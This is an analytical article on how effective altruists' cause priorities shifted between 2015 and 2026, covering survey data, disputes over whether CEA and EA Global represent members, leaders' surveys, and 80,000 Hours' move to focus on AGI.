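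Disagreement over causes appears more important in later data. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* covers a follow-up survey from the winter of 2023–24, about a year after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. Among people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22% cited cause prioritisation as a very important reason, and 16% cited an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as one. They cited leadership and scandals about as often. The survey only captured people still close enough to the movement to answer it.

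One of the survey's researchers has suggested estimating departures indirectly. Researchers could use the 2019 answers to estimate the rate at which supporters of near-term causes switch to long-term ones, then calculate how far support would have shifted if nobody had left. A larger actual shift would suggest that supporters of near-term causes had been leaving faster, or that newcomers had different priorities.

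### The surveys from 2020 to 2024

AI risk and global poverty have been on the survey's list of causes in every round since 2015, so their ratings are easier to compare over time than those of most other causes. The rest of the list kept changing; in 2020, for example, the survey team dropped improving rationality and decision-making and added movement building and "broad longtermism", meaning work on the long-term future other than reducing existential risks. Later reports call poverty "global health and poverty", a broader description that may appeal to more people.

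The clearest changes Rethink Priorities found between 2015 and 2020 were a steady fall in the average rating of Global Poverty and rises for AI risk and animal welfare. Poverty still had the highest average in 2020, with AI risk and cause prioritisation roughly level behind it. However, AI risk slipped from second to third place in top-priority ratings in 2019, behind climate change. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether this drop reflected the sample, people changing their minds or new recruits, and gave a similar warning about the longer trend.

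Elsey reports, from about 3,000 responses, that by the end of 2022 AI risk and global poverty were the two highest-rated causes, with biosecurity close behind. The rise in support for AI risk may partly reflect a change in the sample. Highly engaged respondents (the top two steps of the five-step scale) tend to favour AI risk, and their share grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. But ratings of AI risk rose among both more and less engaged respondents, so this change can't be the whole explanation.

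The change in the mix of highly engaged and less engaged respondents may not explain much of the rise. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating to a long-term cause and not to a near-term one, compared with 26% of the less engaged. If those rates had been the same in 2019, the change in the mix would have raised the overall figure by only about two percentage points. This check covers only engagement, though, and poverty supporters in both groups may still have been leaving.

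The engagement scale, like the 2018 measure of career change, may favour some causes over others. A commenter on Elsey's report objected that the scale gives more weight to direct work, so equally committed people who support poverty work in other ways count as less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment or impact, but pointed out that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also favoured long-term causes over near-term ones more than other respondents did.

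*Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the latest published round, which took place in 2024. In it, 35% of respondents rated AI risk as the top priority, and 30% rated global health and poverty as the top priority. About 70% rated each cause as top or near-top.

That 70% is a large increase for AI risk. The corresponding share was about 45% in 2017 and between 44% and 49% in 2019, so most of the growth in broad support seems to have come after 2019. Support for poverty did not fall as support for AI risk rose. The share rating poverty top or near-top was 65% in 2018 and 62% in 2019, a little lower than in 2024, although the broader name makes the comparison inexact. AI risk mostly caught up with poverty without pushing it out of the leading group, much as it had among the 184 people in the panel.

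Among existential risks, the most recent growth in support was also specific to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, average ratings rose only for AI risk and animal welfare, while those for biosecurity and other existential risks declined. Average agreement that the long-term future is the most important consideration fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A general turn towards longtermism would not produce this pattern. One reader of the results suggested that it arose because many people now expect dangerous AI within ten years, so they can worry about it without caring about distant generations.

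The researchers replied that support for AI risk was still linked to longtermism. People who rated AI risk highly wanted to give longtermist causes almost twice as large a share of the movement's resources as other respondents did, and they were more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most. A gap also remained between highly engaged and less engaged respondents. The highly engaged allocated 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term work to help people, compared with 29.7% and 45.8% among the less engaged.

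## What the results were taken to mean for the movement's direction

Rethink Priorities' 2018 cause report contains no recommendations. The post won an EA Forum prize, partly for making the data easier to find, but it drew only a short discussion, mostly about how to interpret the results. People argued about the movement's direction in other posts. Those written before the report rely on the 2017 survey or earlier ones, while later posts mostly use the 2019 survey.

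One later post cited the 2018 report to support the claim that most respondents were longtermists in some broad sense. A reply pointed to the 2019 survey as clearer evidence, although the people who chose the long-term future in that survey were the largest group but not a majority. In *Most recent EA giving prioritization survey*, a Forum thread from around 2024, a user said they had cited the 2019 results for nearly the opposite purpose, to answer people who said that EA was all about AI risk. One of the researchers replied that poverty and AI risk still had very similar ratings.

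### Too much poverty, then too much AI

In July 2017 the philosopher Michael Plant complained that the movement advertised itself as a way to fight poverty, although many members thought other problems mattered more. He warned that newcomers who joined to fight poverty might feel deceived. Plant wanted organisations to be open about their priorities, and those that recruit for the whole movement to set out the best causes under several moral views without endorsing one. He argued that a movement known for a single view loses the critics who could correct it, attracts fewer people and wastes effort on internal fights.

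The survey only partly supported his argument. A commenter pointed out that poverty had been the most popular cause in 2014 and 2015, and was again in the 2017 data, which the team had not yet published. Marketing that emphasised poverty might therefore represent members fairly well. But the other causes combined had more support, which favoured a more varied presentation. Plant thought the figures fitted his suspicion that organisations and their leaders had different priorities from ordinary members.

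He also argued that the priorities of 80,000 Hours made sense only to someone who wanted to maximise happiness over the whole future. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd disagreed. He supposed a 10% chance of advanced AI within the lifetimes of people now alive, and a 10% chance that it then causes a disaster that kills everyone. The expected toll would be 1% of the world's population, or about 75 million people, which is between one and two million a year. That would keep AI among the top causes even for someone who gave future generations no weight. The result depends on two rough guesses. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the toll would be a tenth as large.

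A year later, in the summer of 2018, the complaint had almost reversed. Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, argued that the movement's public materials gave AI and other existential risks far more space than members' views justified. He quoted a reader's count showing that AI took up 45.7% of the pages about causes in the new EA Handbook. Savoie himself counted 11.5 hours of talks on existential risk at that year's EA Global, the movement's main conference, compared with 4.5 on animal welfare and 3 on global poverty.

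The conference's curator, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), got a very different distribution: 25% of talks on AI and other catastrophic risks, 21% on animals and 14% on global health and development, with the rest on policy, movement-building, rationality and other topics. Savoie had left out general talks, but this explains only part of the gap. Among talks on the three main causes, existential risk took up 61% of the time by his count and made up 42% of the talks by the curator's. The two also disagreed about how to classify individual talks.

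Savoie proposed measuring representativeness against a sample of the whole movement, and named the EA Survey as one possible source. He wanted the sample to be random, which the survey's is not. He was open to looking separately at people who had been involved longer or donated more, since they might be better informed. But he distrusted surveys of leaders chosen by a single organisation, and surveys of people at EA Global. He argued that people who dislike the programme stop coming, so those who remain appear to endorse it.

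Savoie suggested, among other rules, that anything presented as representing EA should give at least 20% of its space to each of existential risk, animals and poverty. This differs from matching members' views. By the curator's figures, existential risk got roughly its proportional share of talks, poverty about half its share and animal welfare twice its share, compared with one reader's tally of top priorities in the 2018 survey, which came out after Savoie's post. A strictly proportional conference would have had fewer talks about animals, which Savoie was not asking for.

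### Whose opinions should count

Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe (2018) replied to Savoie's post shortly afterwards on behalf of CEA, which runs the EA Forum. They wrote that the movement should be "cause-impartial", meaning that it should choose causes by estimating their impact rather than favouring any at the outset. An organisation can be cause-impartial and still end up with firm views about which causes are best. They also distinguished work that describes the community from work that tries to guide it. They thought the newsletter, the Forum and EA Global should mostly describe the community, whereas helping members into jobs that CEA considers high-impact is a way of guiding it.

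The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had not decided whom its work should represent. Representing everyone who identifies as an effective altruist might mean covering issues that experts agree are not very important, while representing only community leaders might mean neglecting what the great majority of members care about. CEA expected to settle on some mixture of the two but did not know how it would work. In the meantime, it was consulting about 25 outside advisers on conference content, revising the Handbook and choosing new managers for two of its funds.

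One commenter liked the policy but doubted that CEA was following it. Staff of the London group had worried that they would need to focus more on the far future to get CEA funding, and CEA said on its website that it was more optimistic about people who shared its longtermist outlook. Vaughan replied that longtermism was "emerging as an intellectual consensus in the movement".

Another commenter, who did contract work for CEA, cited the 2017 survey against this. More people had given top priority to poverty than to AI and other far-future work combined, and poverty charities had received by far the most donations. The commenter doubted that longtermists who backed poverty work on practical grounds could explain the numbers. Vaughan answered that he had meant "the influence-weighted opinion of EAs or something like that", not the view of the typical member. He admitted that he might be wrong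 even about this, because the influential people he knew might not be representative.

The two commenters disagreed about whether more influential members' opinions should count for more, which no survey can settle. Neither disputed the survey's figures. A third commenter thought that weighting opinions by influence was circular. He argued that CEA had so much power over the community that any view it promoted would eventually become the consensus, because people who rejected it would leave.

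### Asking the leaders

The Leaders Forum was CEA's annual invitation-only meeting for staff of EA organisations, and surveys of its invitees gave some idea of what influential members of the movement thought. When 80,000 Hours published results from the August 2017 meeting, one respondent objected to calling them the views of EA leaders. By his count, 14 of the people surveyed worked at meta organisations, 12.5 at far-future ones, 3 at poverty ones and 1.5 at animal ones (he split people whose organisation covered two causes). The group's preference for meta and far-future work was therefore unsurprising.

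80,000 Hours replied that it had listed the organisations so that readers could judge for themselves. It had chosen those that EAs had founded or mostly led, which excluded some large poverty charities. It accepted that the charity evaluator GiveWell was under-represented, partly because its staff had given only one vote on causes.

CEA ran a similar survey in the summer of 2019, and 33 of the 56 people invited replied. They said what percentage of the community's money, labour and influence should go to each cause over the next five years. On average they allocated 54.3% to long-term causes, 23.5% to near-term causes and 20.3% to meta work, and almost all allocated something to all three.

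Six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and four at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. None of the organisations that CEA named worked only on global poverty, though a few respondents came from organisations too small to name. CEA had looked for people who shape the movement as a whole, which ruled out most staff of charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. In its write-up, CEA warned against treating the results as a consensus and referred readers who wanted more representative data to the 2018 EA Survey. When asked what the community might regret in five years, one leader answered that it might be overfunding AI work, and another thought the bet on AI would probably disappoint.

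### Todd's argument about the core

Critics of these surveys often compare them with the EA Survey, where poverty did much better. In 2020 Todd argued that this comparison misidentified where the movement was divided. About 450 respondents to the 2019 survey had rated themselves at the highest level of engagement. He guessed that about 40% of such people had taken the survey, so the movement probably had around 1,000 of them, far more than had attended the Leaders Forum.

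He then compared the most engaged respondents' top causes with the leaders' ideal budget. These respondents split 48% longtermist, 28% meta and 24% near-term, close to the leaders' 54%, 20% and 24%. When he added people at the second-highest engagement level, the longtermist share was 43% and the near-term share 33%, which he still considered only modestly different from the leaders' budget. The large change came one level lower, where the two most popular causes were Global Poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%).

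Todd concluded that the leaders represented the most engaged one or two thousand people quite well, and that the real divide was between this core and new or moderately involved people. He thought it reasonable to design EA Global around the core's priorities. He opposed attracting newcomers by talking more about poverty and climate change, partly because they might feel tricked when they found out what the core cared about. Plant had made a similar point in 2017, but he wanted the movement to present several moral views side by side.

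Todd acknowledged that he was comparing different measures, since the survey asked people which cause should come first and the leaders divided up a budget. If everyone in a group ranks AI risk first but would spend only 40% of the money on it, AI risk gets 100% on one measure and 40% on the other. Later surveys allow a closer comparison. In 2024, highly engaged respondents allocated 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, well below the leaders' 54.3% in 2019, even though support for AI risk had grown in between. The years and categories differ, so this doesn't refute Todd, but it suggests his method made highly engaged respondents look closer to the leaders than they were.

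He also worried that the engagement scale might be circular, because it mentions working at an EA organisation and attending EA Global, which may be harder for people who aren't longtermists. So he checked the views of EA Forum members, a group Savoie had suggested, and found a similar pattern. People who worked at EA organisations also gave similar answers.

Several readers objected that the agreement might exist because dissenters had left, which these checks did not rule out. One argued that as longtermism became dominant, people who didn't share it would feel less engaged and less inclined to call themselves effective altruists, even if they gave as much as before. Another said it would be good if members had come to agree with the leaders after hearing their arguments, but not if those who disagreed had left.

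Todd replied that he had mentioned this possibility, and that it would change the diagnosis. If so, the problem would be that the core's unusual causes were driving people away, but the leaders would still represent the core. He also knew many more people who had become longtermists than had left over longtermism, though he wasn't sure this held for the whole community. The first reader doubted that all of these apparent converts would describe themselves that way. She wrote that she was agnostic but had put the community's preferences ahead of her own, which might look from outside like a change of mind. Others might have felt they had to act like longtermists to keep their access to the community.

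Moss added that Forum members' priorities had been fairly stable since 2017, with a slight trend towards long-term causes. He thought Forum membership was a more robust measure than the engagement scale, because the Forum at least had some variety of causes. But he noted that supporters of other causes could have been leaving since before 2017. There is too little evidence on departures to settle whether this happened, and Todd's case for building events around the core depends on the answer. If the core consists of the people who stayed after others were put off, designing EA Global for them would continue the process Savoie had described.

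### The Centre for Effective Altruism since 2024

In August 2024 CEA's new chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote that it would put principles first and promote a way of thinking about how to do good over any particular cause. He said AI safety had received the most attention when CEA did have to choose between causes, and he expected this to continue, though he sometimes worried that it could go too far. On the main stages of the 2023 EA Global conferences, 64% of the cause-specific content was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development and 15% about animal welfare. Savoie's disputed count for 2018 works out at 61%, 16% and 24% respectively.

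Robinson attributed CEA's choices to the opinions of its staff, the priorities of its funders and the views of people who had thought a lot about causes. Most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team that focused on global catastrophic risks, and he would have felt it was wrong to spend it on, for example, a conference purely about animal welfare. He had doubts about deferring to experienced people, because surveys of the Meta Coordination Forum, a later gathering similar to the Leaders Forum, could justify more work on existential risk. That work could then influence who was invited to the next forum. *Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, which surveyed 41 invitees, stressed that the group did not make collective decisions.

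Robinson argued against copying the priorities found in community surveys, because members had not all thought equally hard about causes and their views were liable to change. He also did not think CEA existed only to serve them, writing, "I view the community as CEA's team, not its customers".

Several readers disputed this in the comments on Robinson's post, *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*. One pointed out that four of CEA's five programmes provided services to the community. Another, who had helped to start EA Global, argued that much of CEA's power came from people seeing it as the community's representative, so it owed them something in return. A third compared CEA to a centre for medical studies that gets about 80% of its money from people interested only in cardiology. Such a centre, the reader said, may concentrate on hearts but shouldn't have a name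 that suggests a balanced view of medicine. A defender replied that CEA is named after effective altruism, not effective altruists, so its duty is to the idea.

The readers' argument is strongest where CEA runs something the community needs only one of, such as the main Forum. People who dislike CEA's conferences can organise their own, though one commenter pointed out that rivalling the official event is hard.

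CEA has kept to this approach. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Robinson and his chief of staff reported that participation in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, and that its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million. They set goals for growth, reputation and funding, but none for the balance between causes. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, one staff member expected the strategy from 2027 to focus more on working out how to do the most good.

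### 80,000 Hours and the case for concentrating on AI

80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It had ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep its old articles online and be more selective about advertising jobs outside AI. It called the decision a bet and acknowledged that it would leave other causes more neglected.

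In its strategy of May 2026, 80,000 Hours gives five reasons for its focus on AI. AI is progressing rapidly. It could transform the world before people are ready, for example by making coups easier or by pursuing goals of its own. The outcome could be human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Only a few thousand people work on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues. The laws and norms around AI are still taking shape, so people can influence them now. None of these reasons concerns what effective altruists prefer. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of the movement but says it acts on its own views and serves a much wider audience.

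Some objections were about the process. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer accepted that the change might be justified but was wary because the community had so little say in it. Binksmith, replying for 80,000 Hours elsewhere, hoped that an explicit focus would make the organisation's views more transparent, as Plant had asked in 2017. Others worried that 80,000 Hours' reputation would suffer if AI progress levelled off. Since January 2026, its announcement has used "within the next decade" in place of "AGI by 2030". The organisation now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gives neither period a probability above one half.

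A deeper objection is that 80,000 Hours now treats the question of how to do the most good as answered, although asking it was the point of the movement. Koehler, who runs its website, replied that organisations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but reducing AI risk is a much more specific goal than helping people choose careers that do good, and fewer people would still share it if the estimates behind it changed.

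The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that preparing society for AGI should be a major focus of the movement, but far from the only one. He wanted more work on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems, people using AI to seize power, and the governance of space. None of these had its own entry on the 2018 survey's list of causes.

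MacAskill thought an extra person could often do more good outside technical AI safety, because the field already had a strong supply of recruits and some employers paid around a million dollars a year, including shares. He admitted that the newer fields had few organisations ready to hire. He also worried that "principles-first" could become an excuse for keeping the same causes.

The downside for people working on other causes came up again in 2026, after Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, called for a revival of EA communities built around open-ended thinking about how to do good. He described a growing consensus that AI mattered more than any other cause. A commenter who worked on other problems replied that a community can't stay open-minded while treating the priority of AI safety as settled. She wrote that people like her gained less and less from taking part, because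 at conferences they mostly met people who could not help with their work or looked down on it. She argued that the movement was therefore losing the people best placed to notice if it had made a mistake.

She also said that funding for other causes had dried up, but another reader showed that it hadn't. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, had added $175 million to an existing $100 million for GiveWell's work in 2026, and the donor network Founders Pledge had directed $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. She conceded that she had overstated this. But her main complaint was about who still found the community worth joining, and large grants to established charities do little to change that.
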